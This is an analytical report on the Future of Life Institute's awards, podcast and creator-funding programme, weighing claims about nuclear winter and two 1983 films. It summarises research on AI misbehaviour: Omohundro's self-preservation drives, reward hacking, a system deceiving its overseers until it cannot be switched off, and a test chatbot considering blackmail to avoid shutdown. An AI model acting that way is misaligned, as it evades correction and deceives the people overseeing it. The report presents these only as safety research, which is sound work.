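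The research began in 1980, when Jeannie Peterson, an editor at the journal *Ambio*, asked scientists to investigate the environmental effects of a war that used half of the American and Soviet stockpiles, according to KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022). Paul Crutzen and John Birks wrote the most important of the resulting papers, which explained that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun. Richard Turco, Brian Toon and Carl Sagan introduced the nuclear winter hypothesis in a 1983 *Science* paper, and Turco coined the name. The paper had two more authors, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, whom FLI left out of the award. Georgiy Stenchikov worked on a Soviet model that supported the paper's results, and Alan Robock became one of the main researchers in the field.

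The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, sets out the chain of causes:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities alight. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, the separate fires merge into firestorms with powerful rising columns of air.
2. The columns carry soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
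3. The soot absorbs sunlight. This heats the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher still, and leaves the ground darker and colder.
4. Rainfall patterns change and harvests shrink, including in countries that took no part in the war.

According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of recent studies, the cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two to three years after the war.

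### Sagan's campaign and its critics

Sagan, who was already famous for his television series *Cosmos*, took the findings to the public in *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers. His article appeared on 30 October 1983, almost two months before the scientific paper in *Science*.

Sagan also argued that a first strike would threaten the attacker's own survival. Even if the United States destroyed the Soviet arsenal in a surprise attack and suffered almost no retaliation, smoke from burning Soviet cities would spread around the world and could ruin American harvests. Researchers later called this "self-assured destruction". Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and a fierce advocate of American nuclear superiority, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that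 the climate might cool, but argued that the uncertainties were too large for anyone to know.

Large government-funded studies later in the 1980s partly supported both men. They moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a war between the superpowers would cool the planet catastrophically. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in Asia. Too little of the smoke rose high enough to do so, and he later acknowledged his mistake. An oil fire is much smaller than a burning city, so the episode did not refute nuclear winter, but it showed how much the effect depends on how high the smoke rises.

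The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) claims that Reagan and Gorbachev both credited nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race, but FLI does not quote either of them on the subject. Ross, who is sympathetic to the researchers, writes that Gorbachev took the idea far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to cut military spending. The idea of nuclear winter plausibly made both leaders somewhat more willing to reduce their arsenals, but the evidence does not support a claim much stronger than "helped persuade", a phrase FLI also uses.

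### Where the science stands

Several of the later laureates revived the research in 2007, when they began modelling smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan, and found that even these could cool the planet harmfully. They also estimated that a war between the United States and Russia, with arsenals much smaller than in the 1980s, could cause cooling as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, have since published lower estimates.

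The two groups mostly disagree about the second step in the chain. According to Ross, studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling. They conflict on whether burning cities would put that much there. This depends on how much combustible material a modern city contains, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, and how much of the rising soot the rain washes out.

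The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own, left radioactive fallout out of its review, and did not estimate the cooling or deaths from any particular war. It found that uncertainty accumulates along the causal chain and is relatively large for the fires and their smoke, and for the response of food systems and societies. It criticised older studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles could supply. It also criticised some studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one detonation, and asked US agencies to have different research groups run the same cases so that they could compare results. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

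Ross argues that the weapons laboratories play down the danger because they benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture. That may well be true, and his complaint that they do not collaborate with university scientists is reasonable. But many of the university researchers want disarmament, so they have a stake in the answer too, and neither group's motives are evidence of how much soot a burning city produces.

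FLI is much more confident than the committee. In its 2022 announcement, FLI wrote that scientists predict famine and collapse that "would kill most people on Earth", and that "it is now understood" that nuclear winter would cause most of the casualties. Some models do support such results for the largest wars, but a fair summary for the public would add that these models depend on disputed assumptions about fire. Sagan's strategic argument can hold even if those assumptions are uncertain, because a leader who saw even a one in five chance that an attack would ruin their own country's harvests would have a strong reason not to launch it.

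### James Moor, Batya Friedman and Steve Omohundro

FLI gave its 2023 award for two Cold War films and its 2024 award for work on its own main cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) credits the 2024 winners, a philosopher, a design researcher and a computer scientist, with laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety.

- **James Moor**, a professor at Dartmouth College who had died before the award, wrote "What Is Computer Ethics?". He argued that computers are "logically malleable": people can program them to do almost anything that they can describe as logical steps. New uses therefore keep appearing before anyone has rules for them, and Moor called these gaps "policy vacuums".
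- **Batya Friedman**, of the University of Washington, founded value-sensitive design. Its practitioners ask whom a technology will affect and what those people care about, and build the answers into the design from the start.
- **Steve Omohundro** argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop some of the same "drives". A system that wants almost anything will usually do better if it stays switched on, acquires resources and stops people from changing its goals.

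Unlike all the earlier achievements, these cannot be credited with averting a disaster. Smallpox is gone and the ozone hole is closing, but nobody knows yet whether AI will turn out to be safe, so it is hard to show that the winners made the present "dramatically better", as the award requires. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that they gave researchers useful concepts and asked some important questions early.

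The choice also served FLI's advocacy, because FLI's view that people would lose control of superintelligent agents by default derives partly from Omohundro's argument. FLI is free to honour thinkers it agrees with, but this award is weaker evidence of a person's historical importance than one for eradicating a disease.

### Whether famous scientists are "unsung"

Several winners had received some of the highest honours in science, although FLI calls its winners unsung heroes. Foege directed the US Centers for Disease Control from 1977 to 1983, and the Lasker Foundation's *In Memoriam William Foege* records that he won a Lasker award in 2001, partly for his role in eradicating smallpox. Meselson won a Lasker award in 2004, and Rockefeller University's *Matthew Meselson* notes that he belongs to the US National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society. Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize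 in Chemistry with Rowland and Molina for work on ozone. FLI has not honoured Rowland or Molina.

As with Petrov, FLI's criterion allows for honours that came much later. Foege won his Lasker award more than two decades after the last smallpox cases. FLI also argues that scientific honours are different from public gratitude. On its nomination page, it writes of Meselson that "very few people appreciate how his actions prevented" terrible weapons from spreading. This is surely true, and most of Meselson's honours were for biology.

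Neither answer works for Sagan. He was one of the best-known scientists in the world in 1983, and nuclear winter attracted enormous attention, largely because of him. By 2024 FLI was describing winners as people who "have not been sufficiently recognized", which could be said of almost anyone who has done something great.

The award does more for people like Zhdanov, Peterson and Andersen than for Sagan. FLI's Richard Mallah wrote that saving the world often comes from "doing the right thing when you're in the right job". That describes an editor who commissioned the right papers, or an official who ran a technical panel, far better than a television star. There is still a practical reason to include Sagan, even if his work was not neglected, because a famous name may bring an audience to the other seven.

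### Twenty-four winners, and none since 2024

FLI gave the award to one person a year from 2017 to 2019, and then to two, three, eight, five and three people in successive rounds. The 24 winners received $50,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. In October 2026, FLI's communications page still listed the number of winners as 18, which does not match the total after any year's award.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have given no award in 2025, and none in 2026 up to early December. At the end of 2024, FLI wrote in *2024 in Review* (2024) that it presents the award "every year". But in September 2026 its list of winners still ended with 2024, and in December the recent projects on its home page were all about AI. FLI has not announced an end to the award and still invites nominations. It could still present a 2026 award this month, since it presented the 2020 and 2024 awards in the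 second week of December.

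## The 2023 award and the claim that two films reduced the risk of nuclear war

In November 2023 FLI gave its award to five people for their work on two 1983 films about nuclear war. Walter Parkes and Lawrence Lasker wrote *WarGames*, a cinema thriller. Brandon Stoddard, an executive at the American television network ABC, conceived *The Day After*, which Edward Hume wrote and Nicholas Meyer directed. FLI honoured them for reducing the risk of nuclear war "through the power of storytelling". The award is FLI's clearest historical argument that fiction can change policy, and FLI has an interest in that argument being right because it makes films itself.

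In *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager hacks into a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) without realising what it is, and nearly starts a third world war. *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in the Kansas City area before and after a nuclear attack. Most of them are dead or dying by the end. In *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, a history of the film's reception, Overpeck (2012) describes the film as a rebuttal of official reassurances about nuclear war. One defence official had said that people could survive by covering ditches with doors and earth, "if there are enough shovels to go around". Stoddard called the film apolitical, but Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar".

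### What FLI claims

FLI set out its case in a press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023). It argues that the films worked in three ways:

1. *WarGames* prompted President Reagan to look into the weaknesses of American defence computers and, 18 months later, to issue the first presidential directive on computer security.
2. *The Day After* reached more than 100 million Americans and "galvanised support for disarmament".
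3. *The Day After* also "changed his mind about nuclear policy", as Reagan's memoirs reveal, and so led him to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987.

FLI called its video about the award "How two films saved the world from nuclear war". Some journalists were almost as confident. In the CNN article *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, Lowry wrote that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War".

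### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

The screenwriters of *WarGames* were not sure their plot was possible. They knew that hackers could find computers by dialling every telephone number in an area, but they assumed the military kept its machines off public lines. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and asked Willis Ware, an engineer there. Ware had helped to design NORAD's software, and had warned in a 1967 paper that outsiders could break into networked computers. He told the writers that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

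Reagan saw the film because Lasker knew him. The Reagans had often come to dinner with Lasker's parents, and Lasker recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he rang Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening. According to the Reagan Library's log of the president's films, the screening took place at Camp David on 4 June, the day after the film opened.

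Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed the rest from interviews with participants and documents in Reagan's library. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". This led to a series of studies, and on 17 September 1984, 15 months after he saw the film, not 18, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It warned that hostile foreign powers were already breaking into the new computers that American agencies and companies were buying.

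The evidence that the film caused the directive is strong. Donald Latham, who supplied Vessey's answer and was the directive's main author, already understood the danger. He knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications. Ware had been giving warnings for 16 years with little effect. The government therefore already knew about the problem, but no president had been asking about it. Someone would surely have written a national policy on computer security eventually, so the film probably brought it forward, perhaps by several years.

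NSDD-145 originally put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones, but Congress passed a law overriding it. The film also influenced Congress directly. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking.

None of this shows that *WarGames* made nuclear war less likely. The directive dealt with spies, criminals and terrorists getting into computers and communications, and FLI offers no evidence that any of them could have triggered a launch. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, says that both superpowers later took systems offline and put more people in the loop, but he gives no source. If NORAD had an open telephone line, closing it would have been worthwhile, but nobody has shown that it was closed or how dangerous it was.

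Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down incoming missiles, in March 1983, before he saw the film. The Washington Times (2018) nonetheless connects the film with his support for the plan.

### Reagan's response to *The Day After*

Reagan watched *The Day After* on tape at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public saw it. In his diary that day, he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). He concluded that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". It was already his policy to maintain a deterrent, meaning an arsenal strong enough to dissuade the Soviet Union from attacking.

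His later entries offer no more support for FLI's claim. On 18 November Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to argue that "it shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing". His secretary of state, George Shultz, went on ABC immediately after the broadcast to make that case. On the day of the broadcast Reagan wrote about an Errol Flynn film he had watched and did not mention *The Day After*. Three weeks later he was still complaining about "pacifist loud talkers".

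FLI relies on Reagan's memoir, *An American Life* (1990). By Overpeck's account, the film depressed Reagan and showed him that nobody could win a nuclear war. When he realised that some American and Soviet military personnel thought otherwise, he ordered faster research on missile defence. He also went ahead with deploying new American missiles in Europe, because he thought this would push the Soviets to resume negotiations. Overpeck concludes that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy". On this reading, the memoir is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's feelings and may have strengthened one of his beliefs, but poor evidence that it changed his policy, let alone led him to sign a treaty four years later.

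Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended the Camp David screenings, goes further, telling MEL Magazine that it is "just not true" that films influenced Reagan's nuclear policy, because the president had formed his views long before. Weinberg may be protecting Reagan's reputation, since few politicians want to be seen as getting their policies from films. But he also said that *WarGames* had reinforced Reagan's commitment to removing the nuclear threat, which would be a modest influence.

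### Other causes of the thaw

The INF Treaty led to the destruction of more than 2,500 nuclear weapons, according to The National Interest. At least four things besides the films could explain why Reagan became more willing to negotiate, or why the negotiations succeeded.

Reagan's officials had begun teaching him about nuclear war before either film came out. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes what amounted to an accelerated course in nuclear command and control in November 1981. He had asked for a full war plan that October, and the military briefed him on it on 18 November 1983, two days before ABC showed *The Day After*. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience". According to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, he learned that even a "winnable" nuclear war would kill at least 60 million people.

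Reagan was also learning how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Earlier in November 1983, they had almost mistaken Able Archer, a NATO exercise, for preparations for a real attack. On the day of the war-plan briefing, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it did not intend to attack. The National Security Archive reports that after seeing more intelligence about the scare, he wondered whether they really saw America as a threat and wrote, "I'd like to go face to face & explore this with them."

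The treaty also required Soviet agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed for the Soviet Union and needed to save money on weapons, came to power only in 1985. Reagan himself thought the new American missiles in Europe would bring the Soviets back to negotiations, and supporters of his tough policy can credit the treaty to that pressure.

The war scare explains Reagan's interest in talks better than the film does. He wrote at the time that he should talk to the Soviets because they were afraid, but after seeing *The Day After* he wrote that America needed a deterrent. The film may still have contributed. He saw it within weeks of the scare and the briefing, and it may have changed how he listened to his generals. Nobody can separate these influences now. FLI has also complicated its own case by crediting nuclear winter research, in its 2022 award, with helping to end the same arms race.

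### What *The Day After* did to its audience

About 100 million people watched the broadcast, on 62% of the television sets then in use. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop building weapons, had high hopes for it. They organised viewing parties, and doctors from one group appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one activist said. Conservatives feared the activist was right, and some predicted mass hysteria.

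Researchers knew about the broadcast weeks ahead, so many surveyed people before and after it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports two random national telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, one taken before the film and one after. It also counts calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports a survey of households two weeks before the broadcast and a second survey of the same people afterwards. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviews the research on the film, including a study by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman. The table combines the main results from Fiske's review and from Schofield and Pavelchak.

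| Measure | Result after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Time spent thinking about nuclear war | Rose, then faded after several weeks |
| Expected chance of surviving a nuclear war | Fell |
| Wish to survive one | Fell |
| Worry and hopelessness | Rose in some studies |
| Requests to antinuclear groups for information | Rose |
| Intention to take antinuclear action | Rose, especially among viewers |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |

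The last result matters most for FLI's claim, and it is very consistent. Fiske cites 14 reports that found no effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy. Their samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the researchers questioned people from minutes to months after the film. Feldman and Sigelman found that viewers became more pessimistic about shelters, food and medical care after a war. Less educated viewers in particular worried and thought more about the subject, but their opinions on policy did not change.

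Fiske's explanation is that the film made people think about nuclear war more, which tends to strengthen whatever reaction they already have. A television news programme followed two families who disagreed about disarmament, and both came away more convinced of their own views. The husband in one called the film propaganda, while the other family thought it would make people less complacent. Opinion also had little room to move, because 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if the Soviets joined it. The film also showed the results of a war without discussing how to prevent one.

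The film may even have helped Reagan. Crossen and colleagues found that viewers rallied round the president, although many people had expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. Part of the reason may be that they did their second survey on the night Shultz was on air defending the administration.

Researchers in most of these studies could not randomly assign people to watch the film, as modern persuasion experiments do. People chose whether to watch, so viewers and non-viewers differed from the start. Schofield and Pavelchak also found many of the same changes in people who had not watched, which suggests that the publicity was responsible for much of the effect. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss the effect of publicity, as would the national survey on the evening of the broadcast, because its first round came after weeks of press coverage.

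Small effects are also hard to detect. Comparing two random samples of 1,000 people each would usually miss a real shift of three percentage points, even though a shift of that size among 100 million viewers would be three million people. But if the film had greatly increased support for disarmament, at least some of the 14 reports should have shown it.

The evidence on political action is mixed. Newspapers reported that the White House switchboard needed a day to tally its calls, but the studies Fiske reviewed found no flood of protest to the government or the media. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to do anything about nuclear war, even though more of them intended to try. Fiske also found that activists stand out for believing that political action works, so a film that weakens this belief could undo some of the good it does by getting people's attention.

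*The Day After* also came too late to have started the movement against nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people had already marched against them in New York in June 1982. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that the public's expectation of nuclear war peaked that year and was already falling when the film came out. The predicted panic did not happen. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a telephone survey of parents the night after the broadcast, found that the film had not upset children very much overall, although older children were more upset than younger ones.

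A later series with the opposite politics also did little to change opinion. In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, about a Soviet occupation of the United States. William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, polled people before and after it. According to EPPC (1987), a conservative research centre, the share who thought America spent too much on defence fell from 45% to 42%, and the share who thought it spent too little stayed at 15%.

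### Reaching the public and reaching a president

Some of the claims in FLI's argument are much better supported than others. Below, a link is called "documented" if records or participants' testimony directly support it, "plausible" if the evidence fits but does not establish it, and "asserted" if the claim goes beyond the evidence.

| Link | Grade |
|---|---|
| Reagan saw *WarGames* and asked whether it could happen | Documented |
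| His question led to NSDD-145 | Documented |
| NSDD-145 reduced the risk of nuclear war | Asserted |
| *The Day After* had a huge audience | Documented |
| It increased public support for disarmament | Asserted, against the survey evidence |
| It depressed Reagan | Documented |
| It made him somewhat keener to negotiate | Plausible |
| It changed his mind and led him to sign the INF Treaty | Asserted |

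The evidence that a film can change policy by reaching one powerful viewer is much stronger than the evidence that it can do so by changing the opinions of millions. Of the two films, only *WarGames* clearly changed policy this way. It raised a factual question on which Reagan had no settled view, and an official who already knew the answer was available to write the policy. *The Day After* dealt with a subject Reagan had been arguing about for years, and much like Fiske's ordinary viewers, he came away in a darker mood and more convinced of what he already thought.

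Luck also helped *WarGames* reach the president, because Lasker's parents were friends of the Reagans. The Reagan Library's log lists more than 350 film screenings during the presidency. Bankston, who works on technology policy, could think of no film that had influenced his field more directly than *WarGames*. Experts can improve their chances of reaching a president by advising film-makers. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that many scientists advise on films to frighten people into supporting a cause, which he calls "the *WarGames* effect". Some of the scientists who advised on two asteroid films in 1998 wanted people to take the danger seriously, and public hearings on the subject followed.

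A mass audience can matter even if nobody in it changes their mind, because politicians may respond to what they fear the public will think. *The Day After* worried the White House enough that Shultz went on national television to say the administration was committed to reducing the number of nuclear weapons. But he spent most of the appearance defending existing policy, and the polls suggest that his defense worked.

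FLI came closest to the *WarGames* approach when diplomats in Geneva watched *Slaughterbots*. But its task was harder, because many governments had to agree to a treaty on autonomous weapons, including some that wanted to build the weapons, while NSDD-145 needed only Reagan's signature.

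## The podcast, and grants to other people's channels

FLI's podcast features long conversations with experts and has a fairly small audience. Like *WarGames*, it might matter a great deal if it reaches the right people. Since 2025, FLI has also paid creators with large followings to talk about the dangers of AI.

### Three hosts and a narrower subject

Pod Engine's directory entry, *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, dates the first episode to 22 December 2015. Ariel Conn was hosting by 2016, when FLI called the recordings its "Audio Files". Lucas Perry presented a separate series on AI alignment, which includes *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. He was hosting the main podcast by 2021. FLI relaunched the podcast in 2022, and the staff list in its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) includes both Perry and Gus Docker as hosts. Docker, who studied philosophy and computer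 science in Copenhagen, now hosts and directs the podcast.

Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast* listed 269 episodes as of 12 June 2026, almost twice the "140+" on FLI's own site. They total about 310 hours. The typical episode is an interview of just over an hour, although some last more than two. FLI promises a new episode "each week" on its podcast site, but it released 15 in the first 23 weeks of 2026.

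The Future of Life Institute has also produced several limited series. The alignment series ran to 29 episodes between 2018 and 2020. *Not Cool*, a series on the causes and effects of climate change, had 27 episodes in three months of 2019, about half of that year's 55 episodes. An eight-part series in 2023 was about imagined worlds of 2045.

FLI has not made another climate series, and the podcast is now almost entirely about AI. In spring 2024 it still covered other risks. The journalist Annie Jacobsen described how a nuclear war might unfold, in an episode between two with guests on superintelligence. But the 12 latest episodes FLI listed in June 2026 were all about AI, including two on whether it can cure cancer. Several dealt with chatbots and children or the family, which are concerns of the wider coalition that FLI is trying to build.

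### Episodes from 2016, 2021 and 2025

*Transcript* (Conn, 2016) brings together Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google to OpenAI, and Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. Researchers there kept insisting that they wanted to discuss only short-term problems, but the problems they described, such as control and transparency, would apply to advanced AI too.

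Baum asked Amodei to explain *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper Amodei had recently written with colleagues. Amodei said that a machine-learning system can go wrong because its designers gave it the wrong objective, because checking the right objective at every step costs too much, or because it does damage while it is still learning. He illustrated the first two with a cleaning robot:

- If the robot earns points only for moving a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way.
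- If it earns points for seeing no dirt, it can close its eyes or push the mess into a closet. Researchers call this reward hacking.
- If it asks its owner about every object before throwing anything away, it will make no mistakes, but nobody will buy it. It has to work out from a few answers what the owner wants to keep.

Amodei said that he found warnings about AI smarter than humans thought-provoking, but that for now researchers should study the kinds of systems they were already building. He later co-founded Anthropic, and returned to the podcast in March 2022 with Daniela Amodei to discuss the company (Future of Life Institute, 2022).

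The Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021) is more technical. Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, defined an alignment failure as an AI system competently doing something its designers did not intend. If a terrorist builds an AI to bomb a city and it does, that is not an alignment failure, because the AI did what its designer wanted.

Shah's main example was an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained an AI on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and stayed there. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the same reward as getting the coin. Shah called this a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the training rewarded the correct behaviour but the system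 behaved differently in a new situation. In a failure of outer alignment, the reward itself is wrong. Someone might want an AI to tell the truth, for example, but train it to repeat whatever credible-looking websites say.

He then explained how a similar failure could be catastrophic. A very capable system with the wrong goal would realise that people would switch it off if it misbehaved, so it would do what they wanted until they could no longer stop it. Perry asked whether CoinRun showed that an AI might learn almost any goal. Shah said it was not great evidence for that, because machine-learning researchers could probably have predicted the result. Few short videos would have time to explain both the argument for extinction risk and a limit of its best-known demonstration.

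By December 2025 the podcast was paying more attention to companies and governments. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, discussed how competition between companies undermines safety, why current tests are inadequate, and what international rules and audits might be needed before anyone trains a superintelligent model. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose power without any AI rebellion. Roughly, governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work and pay taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, that reason would weaken, and people could lose their political influence along with their jobs. Duvenaud added that property rights might erode too, so savings would not necessarily protect people.

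Critics of the AI companies have become regular guests. Of the five people Docker interviewed in November and December 2025, one had left OpenAI, one ran a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, and one supported whistleblowers inside AI companies. The choice of guests fits FLI's campaign, and many of them know the companies well. But listeners will increasingly need to look elsewhere for the companies' side.

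### How many people listen

FLI publishes very little about the podcast's audience. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports "10,000+ active listeners" but doesn't define the term. FLI's email newsletter had 40,000 subscribers at the time. The *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the podcast a flagship series that is reaching new audiences worldwide, but gives no audience figure.

The podcast accounts for a small share of the views on FLI's YouTube channel. Michael Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, added up the views in September 2025 while commenting on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a cost-effectiveness study by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen. He counted about 17 million for the channel, including about 12 million for three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast had about one million, or perhaps 4,000 per episode if every episode was on the channel.

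A small audience could be enough. Chen suggested that AI safety videos can introduce people to the subject, persuade them to do something about it, or inform people who already work on it. An hour-long episode with Shah on inner alignment is best suited to informing specialists, and 10,000 listeners would be a lot if many were AI researchers or government advisers, but FLI has not said who they are.

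FLI also edits the interviews into highlight reels for people who would never listen to a whole episode. In December 2025 it announced one of Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, on why AGI threatens human extinction, and one of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on how the AI race ends in disaster. Trazzi's similar clips give some idea of what these reels can achieve. His most popular TikTok had 1.4 million views and brought him 11,000 new followers, but only about 217,000 people, fewer than one in five viewers, watched it to the end.

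Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, decided not to make short videos because their makers have little influence over their viewers. He pointed out that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less per view for them than for long ones. Reels also tend to leave out qualifications like the one Shah made about CoinRun, especially when the editor wants the most alarming few minutes.

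### The Digital Media Accelerator

FLI also reaches new people by paying creators they already watch. In 2025 it launched the Digital Media Accelerator for creators who have a following and want to raise awareness of AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists the kinds of work FLI might fund, such as a series of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account for daily AI news, a newsletter about new safety research, or a few videos on jobs and AGI from an established education channel. FLI is especially interested in people who will keep talking about AI safety in their regular output.

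Recipients must disclose FLI's support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This wording could allow either a spoken acknowledgement at the start of a video or a line at the bottom of its description, though far more people would notice the spoken one.

In September 2026 FLI announced that it was giving priority to three topics:

1. the AI industry's "race-to-replace", and how to move to a "more pro-human path"
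2. emerging risks, growing harms and worrying incidents involving advanced AI
3. how people could lose control of advanced AI, and what would follow

Creators could reach different conclusions about the second and third subjects, but the first already implies one, because "pro-human" is the slogan of FLI's political campaign.

Ben Cumming of FLI said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that the institute had funded 30 projects by spring 2026. The application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. That would equal the total the Future of Life Award has paid its winners, and would be more than half of the $2.1 million FLI spent on education and outreach in 2024.

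FLI's page for the accelerator does not name the recipients or give the size of any grant. By contrast, the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Complexly* (2026), a public grant record, names the company behind the YouTube channel SciShow and lists the grant's purpose as two years of videos on nuclear risk. FLI publishes many of its larger grants, including $150,000 in 2024 to Tarbell, which pays established journalists to report on harms from AI. It could easily do the same for the accelerator.

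### Is this bought opinion?

The Inquirer's report describes a broader effort to recruit influencers, in which FLI is one of several funders. At an event in Berkeley, about a dozen creators were finishing an eight-week fellowship that required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to ban superintelligence, had attracted just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap" and that much of the public now gets its information from creators.

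Critics object that viewers trust a creator because they believe the opinions are the creator's own. In September 2026 the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying firm had offered her a large sum to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu's commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), the firm had already written the script, chosen the papers to cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused the offer. The firm would not name its client, and nothing connects the offer with FLI.

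Huxiu does link the practice to FLI's 2026 advertising campaign. People First, a public relations company working on the campaign, has been recruiting construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans as creators. Huxiu argues that both sides of the AI debate pay ordinary people to appear in their messages and give them ready-made emotions to express. It says that Build American AI, which opposes regulation, pays creators $5,000 for an optimistic post.

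The industry's side seems to have been less open about it. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, and most of their posts did not mention payment. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, so it has an interest in the result, but it has published its data.

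Hank Green, who hosted the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, replied most directly to the charge. He told the Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with people on different sides. He said his own view leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the sponsorship had clearly not bought his opinion. FLI's main safeguard is its disclosure rule.

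The accelerator differs from what Hossenfelder described. FLI invites people who are already interested in AI risk to propose their own work, so it probably increases how much they say more than it changes what they believe. This still affects the public, because someone who hears the same warning from five channels may take it as five independent judgements, when FLI paid for all five and chose them partly because they agreed with it. A disclosure on each video does not fully solve this, because few viewers will notice that the funder is the same. A public list of grants would at least let journalists check which channels FLI funds.

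Creators also face pressure to attract views. Spartz told the Berkeley audience about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, after which it got 10 million views. Huxiu complains that headlines and short videos about Anthropic's blackmail tests left out that the researchers had deliberately blocked every acceptable way out. YouTube rewards that kind of omission whether or not the video is sponsored. A funder could counter this pressure by insisting on accuracy, but the accelerator's page asks for content that audiences can "understand and relate to" and does not mention fact-checking.

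### Viewing minutes per dollar

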